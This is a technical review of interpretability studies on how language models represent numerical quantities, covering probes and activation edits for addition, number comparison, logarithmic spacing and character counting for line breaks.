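Addition is an unusually clear test of proportionality because the correct response is known in advance. If an edit raises one addend by 300, the sum should rise by exactly 300. Errors can also help show how a model stores numbers. A model that stores a number as a position on a scale should miss by small amounts, whereas one that stores each digit separately should get single digits wrong.

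### Probes for the addends and the sum

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave Llama 2 (7B and 13B) and Mistral 7B 9,000 addition questions whose addends had 2 to 10 digits. They trained ridge regressions to predict the base-2 logarithm of each addend from the hidden state at its last digit, and the base-2 logarithm of the model's answer from the hidden state at the last token of the question.

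R² was high at every layer, but at every layer, fewer than half of the predictions were within 1% of the true number. A high R² is easy to reach here because the numbers differ so much in size. A probe that detected only how many digits a number had would reach an R² of about 0.99. In the first layer of the smaller Llama 2, the predictions did form flat bands, one for each digit count, and only later layers separated numbers of the same length. Numbers in natural text are harder to predict. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, the probe that was nearly perfect on artificial examples had an R² of only 0.51 on numbers from scientific papers.

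### Replacing an addend with 9999

To find out which hidden states affect the answer, Zhu and colleagues used activation patching on Mistral 7B with four-digit sums. They recorded the normal answer o, changed the first addend to 9999 and recorded the new answer o'. Patching one hidden state from the 9999 run into the original question gave a third answer, o*. The effect of the patch is

E = |o* − o| / |o' − o|

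E is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it changes the answer as much as rewriting the whole addend does. For 5678 + 1234, o is 6912 and o' is 11233. Patching the token for the 5 gives 10912, so E is 4000/4321, or 0.926. The table gives E for the answers that Zhu and colleagues report for patches at layer 8.

| Digit patched | Answer | Addend that would give this answer | Change in sum | E |
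|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6912 | 5678 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 10912 | 9678 | 4000 | 0.926 |
| 6 | 7212 | 5978 | 300 | 0.069 |
| 7 | 6932 | 5698 | 20 | 0.005 |
| 8 | 6913 | 5679 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| All four | 11233 | 9999 | 4321 | 1 |

Each answer is exactly right for an addend with that one digit changed to 9. Patching the 6 also produces the correct carry, which raises the thousands digit of the sum from 6 to 7. E does not reflect this accuracy, because the last digit scores almost zero even though the response is perfect. E also does not distinguish increases from decreases, so an answer of 2591, which is 4321 too low, would score 1. Zhu and colleagues intend the measure only for qualitative comparisons.

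The result for the 8 is the most informative. The probes decode the value of the whole addend from the state at its last digit, and in the 9999 run they can decode 9999 there. If later layers took the addend's value from this state, the patch should have added 4321 to the sum, but it added only 1. Zhu and colleagues conclude that each digit affects the result independently, although patches to the last digit in early layers had a larger effect than they expected, for reasons they could not identify.

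Mistral splits numbers into single digits, so it isn't surprising that each digit's token mainly supplies that digit. The model could still combine the digits into a single value later. Patching the addends' tokens had a large effect before layer 14 but little effect after layer 20, where patching the last token of the question mattered instead. Testing whether the model stores the sum as a single value therefore requires editing that last token.

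### Pushing the answer upwards

Zhu and colleagues added a vector of length 2 along the probe's direction for the sum in six consecutive layers of Mistral 7B, at the last token of the question and at every generated token. They counted a success whenever the answer increased. Over 1,000 questions, the success rate peaked at 73% for layers 14 to 19, far above the rate for a control that lengthened the hidden state along its own direction. Adding a vector of the same length in the opposite direction lowered answers, with a similar pattern across layers.

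A success rate of 73% is modest evidence for a scale of values, because random wrong answers would be too large about half the time. The size of the change would be more informative, but Zhu and colleagues report it for only one question. For 2936 + 3519, the push at layers 14 to 19 changed the answer from 6455 to 12515. The same push produced gibberish in the first six layers and changed nothing at layers 25 to 30. Since the probe predicts logarithms, a proportional response would multiply every answer by the same factor, which was 1.94 for this question, but one example can't show whether the factor stays the same.

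Zhu and colleagues also ran the experiment that comes closest to testing proportionality. They used a calibrated step that should have raised the probe's reading from o to a chosen higher value, but the model kept answering o. They suggest that the edit moved the state out of the region where the model represents valid numbers. The step may also have been too short.

### A nearby sum or a wrong digit

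Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argue that models store numbers digit by digit. They start from the mistakes that models make without any intervention. The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and they report that a model that gets it wrong is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834.

The two accounts predict different responses to a slight shift. On the first account, the model stores 833 as a position on a line, so a small shift should give 834 or 835, and a larger one should give numbers further away. If random noise moved the position by about 1%, or 8 units, the model would be exactly right about 5% of the time, and most wrong answers would fall within 16 of the correct one.

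Suppose instead the model stores each digit as a point on its own circle, with the ten digits 36 degrees apart. Rotating a digit by less than 18 degrees leaves it closest to its original position, so the answer should not change. A slightly larger rotation should change that digit by one, which gives 834, 843 or 933 depending on the circle. This digit code therefore predicts that the answer changes in steps, rather than gradually as the value code predicts. With random rotations of about 10 degrees on each circle, the model would get all three digits right 80% of the time, and more than 90% of its mistakes would involve only one digit.

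Errors of exactly 10 or 100 are better evidence for telling the accounts apart than a single wrong digit, since 834 also differs from 833 in only one digit. When Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of errors affected one digit, often not the last. The model reads every number up to 999 as a single token, so the pattern can't come from reading digits separately.

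### Changing one digit at a time

Levy and Geva then trained probes to find the circle for each digit. These probes recovered every digit of a number about 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A similar probe for the whole number succeeded less than 1% of the time.

Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and reversed one digit's position on its circle at layer 3, which should change that digit by 5. Reversing the tens digit of 375 should give 325. The exact result appeared in 15% of cases for hundreds, 10% for tens and 15% for units. About half of the answers were close, with the edited digit off by about one. A random answer would be this close nearly 20% of the time for hundreds but only about 0.3% of the time for units, so the 50% rate for units is strong evidence of an effect. When they instead used a straight direction, calibrated to reach a particular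 number, the model gave that number less than 1% of the time.

These edits were large. A reversal is the largest possible change on a circle, and Levy and Geva also multiplied the digit's signal by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with numbers. Rotating a digit gradually at its natural strength would show whether the answer stays constant up to 18 degrees and then jumps.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) contrast the accounts more cleanly in *Modular Arithmetic*. They looked for groups of neurons that respond to one digit position. They ran 347 + 231, which is 578, and replaced the activations of the group for the units digit with those from 261 + 512, which is 773. The answer became 573. A value code would have moved the answer up towards 773, but only the last digit changed, so the answer fell by 5. The table shows how often such swaps in addition problems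 produced exactly the intended mixture of digits.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The problems in these tests involved no carrying, which makes it easier for digits to change independently. The groups are also large, covering about 60% of the neurons in an average layer of Llama 3 8B.

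Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, needed far fewer neurons. In Llama 3 8B, they switched off the 50 neurons most important for the sum's current digit and set the 50 most important for a chosen digit to their usual activations for that digit. This gave the chosen digit in 81.4% of cases for units and 68.1% for tens. For sums that originally ended in 0, the success rates were:

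| New last digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 98.6% | 95.2% | 89.1% | 29.9% | 37.4% | 47.5% | 87.1% | 85.6% | 93.4% |

The digit 9 is furthest from 0 on a line but next to it on a circle. Changing 0 to 9 worked almost as well as changing it to 1, while changing it to digits on the opposite side of the circle was hardest. This fits a circular digit code well, although changing other digits to 4 was also difficult.

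### A rough size and an exact last digit

Although digit edits succeed, a model could also represent a number's overall value alongside its digits. Levy and Geva allow for several redundant representations, and a comparison of possible codes in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, suggests that more than one contributes. In that comparison, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) described the hidden states of numbers from 0 to 99 with several formulas. For each formula, they replaced an addend's hidden state with the state the formula gave for a different addend, and measured how much the logit of the new correct answer rose.

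| State patched in | Rise in logit |
|---|---|
| Original hidden state | 8.34 |
| Line plus circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 | 7.21 |
| Circles only | 6.83 |
| Smooth polynomial | 3.09 |

Size matters even though the line adds little to the circles, because the circle that repeats every 100 also tracks a number's approximate size over this range. A polynomial can follow that circle closely, but it can't follow the faster circles, which help determine the last digit. Size alone therefore seems to produce over a third of the full effect, and the faster circles most of the rest.

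Kantamneni and Tegmark also show why size alone is not precise enough for addition. They fitted a line to GPT-J's states for the numbers 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997, then added numbers using their positions on the line. For sums below 100, fewer than 20% of the answers were correct, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. A rough calculation explains the low figure. An R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of 1.6 per number, or 2.2 for the sum of two, and with a normally distributed error of that size, the result rounds to the correct sum only 18% of the time.

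A model could solve this problem by combining a rough estimate of the sum with its exact last digit. Baeumel and colleagues cite earlier work that found separate pathways for the two in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 47 + 38, an estimate of 83 and a last digit of 5 give 85, the closest number to 83 that ends in 5. An estimate of 79 would give 75, so when the estimate is too far off, the answer should be wrong by exactly 10. About 74% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were 10 too high or too low, which fits this prediction. Its wrong answers were no more likely to be 10 too low when the last digits required a carry, which is evidence against forgotten carries as the cause.

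Unlike the addition method taught in schools, the combined account also doesn't need a separate signal for carrying. Tests for such a signal in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, appeared to succeed only when the carry always coincided with the tens digit of the answer, and failed completely when the two varied independently.

More recently, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. The model answers "What month is six months after August?" by first computing 6 + 8 = 14. When they copied the part of the hidden state that represents this sum into an ordinary addition problem, the model often answered 14, but sometimes 114. A code for the number's value would be unlikely to confuse the two. But circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 give both numbers the same positions, so something else must supply the hundreds digit.

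Feucht and colleagues could also make the model give a chosen sum by setting all the relevant circles at layer 18 to the positions for that number, but only after enlarging the circles tenfold. They therefore describe their account as compelling but incomplete in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire's summary for general readers. The model may hold other information about the sum that the edit does not change.

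A number's size remains prominent in the hidden states. According to *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), the logarithm of a number's size accounts for 55–63% of the variation in distances between number representations, and the number of digits accounts for 8–15%. These percentages do not measure how much size or digit count contributes to an answer, and digit count does not show which digits a number contains.

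If a model does combine a rough size with an exact last digit, gradually pushing along the value direction should change the answer in steps of ten. For 47 + 38, raising the estimate from 83 would leave the answer at 85 until the estimate passed 90, when the answer would jump to 95. This could explain why the calibrated step by Zhu and colleagues had no effect while a larger push did, although in four-digit sums the model would have to hold more than the last digit fixed. Their one printed example, a change from 6455 to 12515, keeps the last digit, but that would happen by chance one time in ten. Recording the last digit across many sums and push sizes would test this directly.

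## Deciding which of two quantities is larger

A comparison has only two possible outcomes, whereas a sum can change by any amount when one of the numbers being added is shifted. When a model is asked whether one person was born before another, its output is the same "yes" for a gap of 2 years as for a gap of 200. Experiments on comparisons therefore need a finer measure than the yes-or-no answer.

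### From a gap to a yes or no

Suppose that later layers compute the gap d between two birth years, and that the logit for "yes" exceeds the logit for "no" by kd. Counting only these two answers, the softmax gives

p(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−kd))

In an invented example, k is 0.1 per year and the gap starts at −20 years, so the correct answer is "no". An edit then adds years to the gap:

| Years added | 0 | 10 | 19 | 21 | 30 | 40 |
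|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −2.0 | −1.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Probability of "yes" | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Most likely answer | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

The most likely answer changes only between 19 and 21 years, while the probability changes with every step. The probability is therefore the better response to plot, but its slope is kp(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and almost zero when the model is nearly certain. Adding 10 years raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but a probability of 0.990 only to 0.996. The logit difference has no upper limit, and here it is a straight line. If the model instead reduced the gap to a binary signal before the edit could act on it gradually, the logit difference would stay near −2 and then jump.

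The shift needed to flip the answer should match the original gap between the two quantities. For two people born 20 years apart, the answer should flip after a shift of 20 years. By recording this shift for many pairs, an experimenter could recover a scale in years from yes-or-no answers alone.

### Changing who was born first

El-Shangiti and colleagues edited Llama 3 8B's internal representations as it compared birth years, death years and latitudes. They took 5,000 entities from Wikidata, dropped those whose values the model could not state correctly, and wrote 5,000 questions comparing pairs of the rest. With the best of ten wordings, the model answered about 75% of the birth-year and death-year questions correctly, but only 56% of the latitude questions. Accuracy on the death-year questions ranged from 50% to 75% depending on the wording.

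Five components from partial least squares predicted each property with an R² above 0.8. The intervention left the first entity alone and shifted the hidden state at the second entity's last token along the first component. In Llama, this changed answers only when applied in roughly the first half of the layers. The paper plots the rates of changed answers without giving the numbers, and it covers only one size of shift.

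The rate also counts changed answers in both directions. Suppose the edit makes the second person's birth year later. For the question "Was X born before Y?", this should turn some "no" answers into "yes" but never the reverse. If half of the original answers were "yes", a clean shift in birth year could change at most half of all answers, and a higher rate would be a sign of damage. Counting the two kinds of change separately would have made the test much stronger with no extra work.

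The model got only 56% of the latitude questions right, so it probably gave the two answers nearly equal probability on many of them, and almost any shift can flip such an answer. This may be why random vectors did nearly as well as the fitted direction. El-Shangiti and colleagues also suggest that the model's near-random answers could explain the small difference.

### Weber's law and logarithmic spacing

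How far a number has to move before a comparison flips depends on the scale that the model uses. Research on human perception offers a candidate. Weber's law, from the 19th century, holds that the smallest difference a person can reliably notice is a fixed proportion of the starting value:

ΔS / S = k

Someone with a Weber fraction k of 0.20 can just tell 12 from 10, and 120 from 100. Logarithmic spacing would produce this pattern if the same amount of noise blurred every position. If the mind or a model places each number n at position log n, the distance from 10 to 12 is log(12/10), or about 0.18, and so is the distance from 100 to 120. With equal noise, pairs with the same ratio are therefore equally hard to compare.

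Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, describe three effects which suggest that people represent numbers on a mental scale. People compare two numbers faster when the numbers are further apart, when they are smaller but equally far apart, and when the ratio between them is larger. Hu and colleagues looked for similar effects in language models, using the similarity of two hidden states as a stand-in for reaction time. For the digits 1 to 9, the effects of distance and ratio were very consistent across tasks, while the effect of size varied in Qwen2.5-Math. These results concern how hidden states are arranged and do not establish whether a model uses that arrangement to compare numbers.

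In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Jon-Paul Cacioli studied how models arrange numbers internally, how they answer, and what effect edits have. The main models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, Cacioli averaged the hidden states over five sentences, then measured the distances between all 325 pairs of averages. In the Llama layers where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, these distances had a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with differences between the numbers' logarithms and 0.51 to 0.69 with differences between the numbers themselves.

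The models' answers were less uniform. The main task compared numbers in mixed formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose from 75.2% when the larger number was 5% greater to 89.2% when it was three times as great. Its estimated Weber fraction was 0.20, which is within the human range, but the confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.36. The absolute difference explained Mistral's answers better than the ratio did. For durations and distances, both models had equally clear logarithmic spacing but answered at chance level, so the spacing alone doesn't enable a model to compare quantities. Mixed units may have contributed to the poor performance, since the models represented "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" quite differently.

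### Four doses at early and late layers

Cacioli trained a ridge regression to predict the logarithm of a number from its hidden state and used the regression's weights as the direction for the intervention. While the models answered 200 comparison prompts, Cacioli added this direction at four doses, from 0.25 to 1.00, and measured the average absolute change in the probability of the answer. Cacioli then repeated the procedure with ten random directions.

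| | Llama, layer 5 | Llama, layer 23 | Mistral, layer 13 | Mistral, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an edit | 78.6% | 78.6% | 74.4% | 74.4% |
| Change in probability | 0.028 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Multiple of the random effect | 4.07 | 1.22 | 2.85 | 2.29 |
| Shape over the four doses | Monotonic | Flat | Monotonic | Flat |

In each model, the logarithmic ordering is strongest at the later layer, but edits there had almost no effect. At Llama's layer 5, where the ordering is weaker, the effect was 4.07 times that of random edits and grew with the strength of the edit. Cacioli concludes that the early layers take part in approximate comparison and that the linear edit does not engage the late layers.

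The ordered response at layer 5 is weaker evidence than the ratio of 4.07, because a small push in a random direction would also tend to produce a steady change. Almost any smooth curve is close to a straight line over a short enough range. The effect is also small, at 2.8 percentage points. An average over doses can't show whether doubling the dose doubled the change.

The direction is uncertain because the regression has 4,096 weights and only 26 numbers to fit. It can fit them perfectly at every layer, even if they are in the wrong order, and many other directions would fit equally well. As a check, Cacioli required the first principal component of the 26 averages to correlate with the logarithm at above 0.80, which supports the general orientation but doesn't determine a single direction.

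Cacioli's preregistered test failed. It used direct comparisons of written digits, which the two models answered with 97.6% and 99.4% accuracy. When a model is nearly certain of its answer, a shift in the logits barely changes the probability, so a logit difference would have been a more sensitive measure. The results in the table come from an exploratory analysis with harder prompts. On another set of direct digit comparisons in the same study, Mistral chose by position and scored only 50%, so its apparent skill seems to depend heavily on the prompt.

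The study also gives two sets of figures for Llama's layer 23. The change is 0.001 in the table but 0.011 in the discussion, which gives 0.009 for random directions. A missing zero in the discussion's figures would explain the difference, because 0.0011 rounds to 0.001 and 0.0011 divided by 0.0009 is 1.22. If the larger figures are right, editing layer 23 moved the answers about 40% as much as editing layer 5, but random vectors at layer 23 moved them nearly as much as the edit did.

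If the smaller figures are right, random vectors also had only about an eighth of their layer 5 effect at layer 23. The late steps may have been too short. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026), a follow-up with the same four doses and ten random directions, gives the step length as the dose times ‖w‖, the length of the probe's weight vector. Such a step changes the number the probe returns by the dose times ‖w‖². Hidden states usually grow as successive layers add to them, so a probe needs smaller weights in later layers to return the same numbers. If the first study used the same formula, its late steps were shorter and moved states that were already larger. A fairer test would use, at each layer, the step that doubles the number the probe returns.

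### A circuit for finding the larger number

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) traces how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares two numbers through its 28 layers. The prompts end with a phrase such as "The maximum of 99 and 61 is", and the model answers correctly for every pair of different two-digit numbers.

The hidden states for the numbers lie on a curve when plotted along two principal components. To find which part of the state affects the answer, Hindupur and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that copying the state's component along it from one prompt into another changes the answer in the intended way. At layer 13, on the last token of the first number, they found a direction u along which the state's component increases roughly with the logarithm of the number.

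In one of their examples, the original prompt contains 12 and 61, and the correct answer is 61. Copying in the component along u from a prompt with 99 and 61 made the model answer 12. The model now treated the first number as the larger one, but still took the number to output from the original prompt. The table gives the share of 400 such cases in which the model produced the whole number in the position it now treated as larger.

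| Component copied | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state at the first number, layer 13 | 0.3% | – |
| Direction u at the first number, layer 13 | 94.0% | – |
| Whole state at the second number, layer 13 | 0% | 11.5% |
| Direction v₂ at the second number, layer 13 | 0% | 78.5% |
| Plane of v₁ and v₂ at the second number, layer 14 | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| Answer direction at the second number, layer 15 | 100% | 65.0% |

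Copying a whole state often did worse than copying one component of it. For the second number, this happened because the state also carries a digit. When the prompt contained 55 and 33 and the copied state came from 70, the model answered 30, combining the first digit of 33 with the last digit of 70. These edits succeeded 98% of the time when judged by the first digit alone. This fits the evidence from addition that models store digits separately, and suggests that comparison relies on a different part of the state, one that tracks size.

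The same explanation doesn't work for the first number, where copying the whole state got even the first digit right in only 7.2% of cases. Something else in the copied state must cancel the effect of u. The training procedure selected u for its power to change the answer, so the model may ordinarily rely on it less than the 94% suggests. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that the method can find shortcuts, and they claim only that these directions are sufficient to change the answer. But a second round of training recovered almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.99, and the later steps of the circuit provide some independent evidence for u.

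In layer 14, an attention head copies the first number's size to the token of the second number. It arrives along a new direction, v₁, nearly perpendicular to the direction v₂ that already carries the second number's size. The state then contains the sum

x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers and the functions f₁ and f₂ rise with them. The two sizes are now coordinates on a plane, and a line across the plane separates the cases where the first number is larger from those where the second is. Neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers only within limited ranges. Neurons in layer 15 combine these partial results and respond positively when the second number is larger and negatively when it isn't. Out of 37,888 neurons in the two layers, Hindupur and colleagues single out 12, and holding these at their unedited values greatly weakened the effect of edits to the plane. By the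 end of layer 15, a single direction encodes which position holds the larger number, as one of two values.

### Where the response should become all-or-nothing

The quantity is therefore graded when it enters the MLP of layer 14 and nearly binary after layer 15, so edits before and after this change should produce different response curves. If an experimenter takes the prompt with 12 and 61 and moves the first number's state along u in small steps, from its position for 12 to its position for 99, the answer should flip when the state passes the position for 61. This is 77% of the way on a logarithmic scale, since log(61/12) / log(99/12) is 0.77, and 56% on a linear scale. If the second number were 30, the flip should come at 43% on a logarithmic scale or 21% on a linear one. For edits along the answer direction in layer 15, the dose needed to flip the answer should hardly depend on the numbers,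 because the state no longer encodes the size of the gap between them.

Hindupur and colleagues ran something close to the first half of this test. They set the two coordinates on the plane in layer 14 to the average positions of chosen numbers, using every combination of 15, 25 and so on up to 95, with 64 prompts for each. The share of answers naming the first number followed the line dividing cases where the first number was larger from cases where the second was, so the model responded to how the two numbers compared. But the numbers were at least 10 apart, which is too coarse to show how sharp the change is. The measure also counts each prompt's most likely answer, so even if the share rose gradually from 0 to 1, each prompt could have flipped abruptly at a different dose. Plotting the logit difference for single prompts would settle this.

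Another possible explanation for Cacioli's result is that the edit to a number's size, at layer 23 of Llama's 32, came after the model had already compared the numbers. The Qwen circuit finishes comparing two numbers just over halfway through the model's layers, and the edits by El-Shangiti and colleagues lost their effect at about the same relative depth in Llama. If so, the failure of Cacioli's edit is little evidence about whether Llama used a logarithmic scale in earlier layers. However, nobody has traced the same circuit in Llama, so this explanation assumes that the two models work similarly.

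A model may also compare two numbers internally without using the result in its answer. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* tested models on pairs in mixed notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. A linear classifier applied to Llama 2 7B's internal representation of the question's last token identified the larger number 98.4% of the time, but the model's own answers were right only 50.8% of the time. The model almost always chose the second number. An edit could reverse the internal comparison in such a model without changing its output.

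In the same study, a regression on the final hidden state could also predict the logarithm of the ratio between the two numbers, so that state contained information about the size of the gap as well as which number was larger. Later layers might not use this information, and the study made no edits during a run that could show whether they do.

### Quantities with units

Real comparisons often involve units, and then no single number in the prompt gives the size. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The correct answer depends on the sign of the margin

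M = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

where r is the written number and s is the size of its unit. For this example, in base 10, M is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. Accuracy was high for large margins and dropped sharply near zero.

As their graded response, Sasaki and colleagues took the difference between the average log-probabilities per token of the two answers. They then tried to predict it with regressions on different features. These are the R² values for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, with "close pairs" meaning a margin of at most 0.2 either way, or a ratio of up to about 1.6:

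| Features | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| True margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Exact differences in number and unit | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

The true margin was bound to predict the model's preference poorly on close pairs, because it hardly varies among them. The differences in number and unit vary widely there, since a large difference in one can offset a large difference in the other, but their signs were far more useful than their exact sizes. In close cases, the model's preference looks like the sum of two fixed contributions, one favoring the larger written number and one favoring the larger unit. Over all pairs, features that marked rough size thresholds as well as signs did slightly better, with an R² of 0.836.

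To test whether the model uses these differences, the researchers trained a subspace for each with distributed alignment search and swapped the subspaces' contents between prompts. The swaps worked best at the last token of the second unit. Swapping the differences changed answers as predicted more often than swapping the two lengths on a common scale, though both beat chance. But each difference's subspace was large, at 512 dimensions, and the score recorded only which answer the model preferred.

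Suppose the model compares 1.2 m with a length in centimetres, and an experimenter gradually raises the represented number of centimetres from 0.5 to 500. If the two votes dominate, the preference for 1.2 m should therefore drop noticeably at 1.2 cm, where the written numbers change order but the length in metres is still a hundred times longer. The preference should change much less at 120 cm, where the correct answer flips. A model that converted both lengths to a common scale would instead change its preference around 120 cm.

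## Counts of characters, words and objects

Experiments on counts test whether an edit can control a quantity that the model computes as it reads. A model can recall that Karl Popper was born in 1902, but it has to compute how many characters it has read since the last line break. Edits to counts change what models write, but few of the experiments recorded how much the count itself changed.

### How a model counts the characters in a line

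Old emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict when the next word will no longer fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, does this. They rewrapped ordinary prose at maximum line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the line breaks with high probability at every width.

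In the main example, the line width is 50 characters, and the unfinished line ends with "also called" at character 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters including its space and full stop, so the line has to break first, whereas "tin" would fit. The model gives the line break a probability of 0.79.

Tokens aren't labeled with their length, so the model has to estimate the character count. Attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention module, do this in the first two layers. They roughly multiply the number of tokens since the last break by a typical length of four characters, then correct for longer or shorter tokens. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

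A linear probe on the hidden state after these two layers predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985. However, when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the states for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Six principal components capture 95% of the variance among these averages. The states also represent the count slightly imprecisely, since a classifier that picks one of the 150 counts is typically off by 5 characters.

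### Comparing the count with the line width

The model stores the width of earlier lines at the line-break tokens, and some attention heads compare this width with the current count. An attention head transforms two hidden states and multiplies them together to get a score, and a high score makes the head read from the earlier token. If the count i and the width k were each stored as a single number, the score would be proportional to i × k, so it would keep rising with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line.

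A curve solves this problem. Suppose that counts and widths lay on a circle, with each character worth an angle θ, and that the head rotated one of them by δ. The score would then be proportional to

cos(θ(k − i) − δ)

which is largest when k − i = δ/θ. If 150 characters made one full turn, θ would be 2.4 degrees, and a rotation of 12 degrees would give the highest score with five characters left. The real curve is more complicated, but the heads do something similar. According to the archival version of the paper, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), the probe directions for count and width have a cosine of at most about 0.25 in the hidden state. After one such head has transformed them, the cosine is close to 1 for widths slightly larger than the count.

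One head can't precisely measure how many characters are left on the line, because it responds about the same way to 5 as to 17. The model adds the outputs of several heads that respond most strongly at different distances, and the sum tracks the number of characters left along a curve that lies mostly in two dimensions. In the model's late layers, this number and the length of the next word are represented in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't, much as in Qwen's circuit for comparing two numbers. On real text, this boundary ranks a position that needs a line break above one that doesn't 91% of the time.

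### Replacing the count

Gurnee and colleagues first removed the subspace representing the count from a single early layer. This greatly worsened the model's predictions where the next token was a line break but had little effect elsewhere. As a control, they used random subspaces of the same size.

They then replaced the count in the "aluminum" example with a series of other counts c. Each edit subtracts the average state for the true count and adds the average state for c:

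h' = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They made this change in three neighbouring early layers, at the last two tokens, and gave the second-to-last token a count six lower. The edit has a natural size, unlike the hundredfold shift that Modell used for release years. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the state changed whether the model broke the line. A similar replacement in the two dimensions for characters remaining also changed the prediction. The paper plots both response curves but doesn't give their values.

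Ideally, the line should break when c + 10 is more than 50, so the answer should change as c passes 40. If the model's estimate had a normally distributed error of 5 characters, the probability of a break would rise gradually, from about 2% at a count of 30 to 62% at 42 and 97% at 50. The unedited model's 79% at 42 suggests a smaller error, which would fit the finding that the representation becomes sharper in later layers.

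As with yes-or-no comparisons, recovering a scale would require flip points from many cases, and this example has only one line width and one next word. Each extra letter in the next word should lower the count at which the answer flips by one. The averages may also contain information about line width. A count of 120 occurs only in lines at least 120 characters wide, so the average state for 120 could also indicate a wide line, which would make a break less likely. Some of the features that track the count respond more strongly in wide lines.

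Gurnee and colleagues also gathered evidence by changing the text itself. The heads that count characters normally attend to the previous line break, but the researchers noticed that some also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, without changing the length of the line, disrupted the prediction of a line break. They tried 180 character pairs, most of which had only a moderate effect. The pairs that drew more attention away from the previous line break tended to disrupt the prediction more.

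### Open models

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), from the technology company T-Tech, looked for the same representation in models with public weights. T-Tech's researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted the line breaks, and trained linear probes at every layer to predict the count. Each range of accuracies in the table covers several sizes of the same model family.

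| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best layer for the probe | R² | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.9–75.1% | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

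The replication recovered the curve, in fewer dimensions and usually in later layers than in Claude. It included no interventions, and T-Tech describes the probe results as correlational rather than causal. In the table, a higher R² does not always come with better line-break prediction. The two Pythia models have nearly the same R², but the larger one predicts line breaks far more often. Gemma 3 4B has a much lower R² than either, yet even the weakest Gemma 3 model matches the larger Pythia on line breaks.

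In Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2, the curve makes one turn in about 155 characters. The lines in the test were at most 150 characters wide, so this period may come from the choice of text. Wrapping the documents at several widths would show whether the period is a fixed property of the models.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B by rewarding it for arranging its hidden states along an idealised helix in order of character count. They never trained it on the correct output. The average line-break error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the output. This connects the shape of the representation to behaviour, but the training may also have helped in other ways. In a parallel experiment on questions about months, similar training raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, but copying only the improved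 part of the hidden states into the original model raised it to 37.3%.

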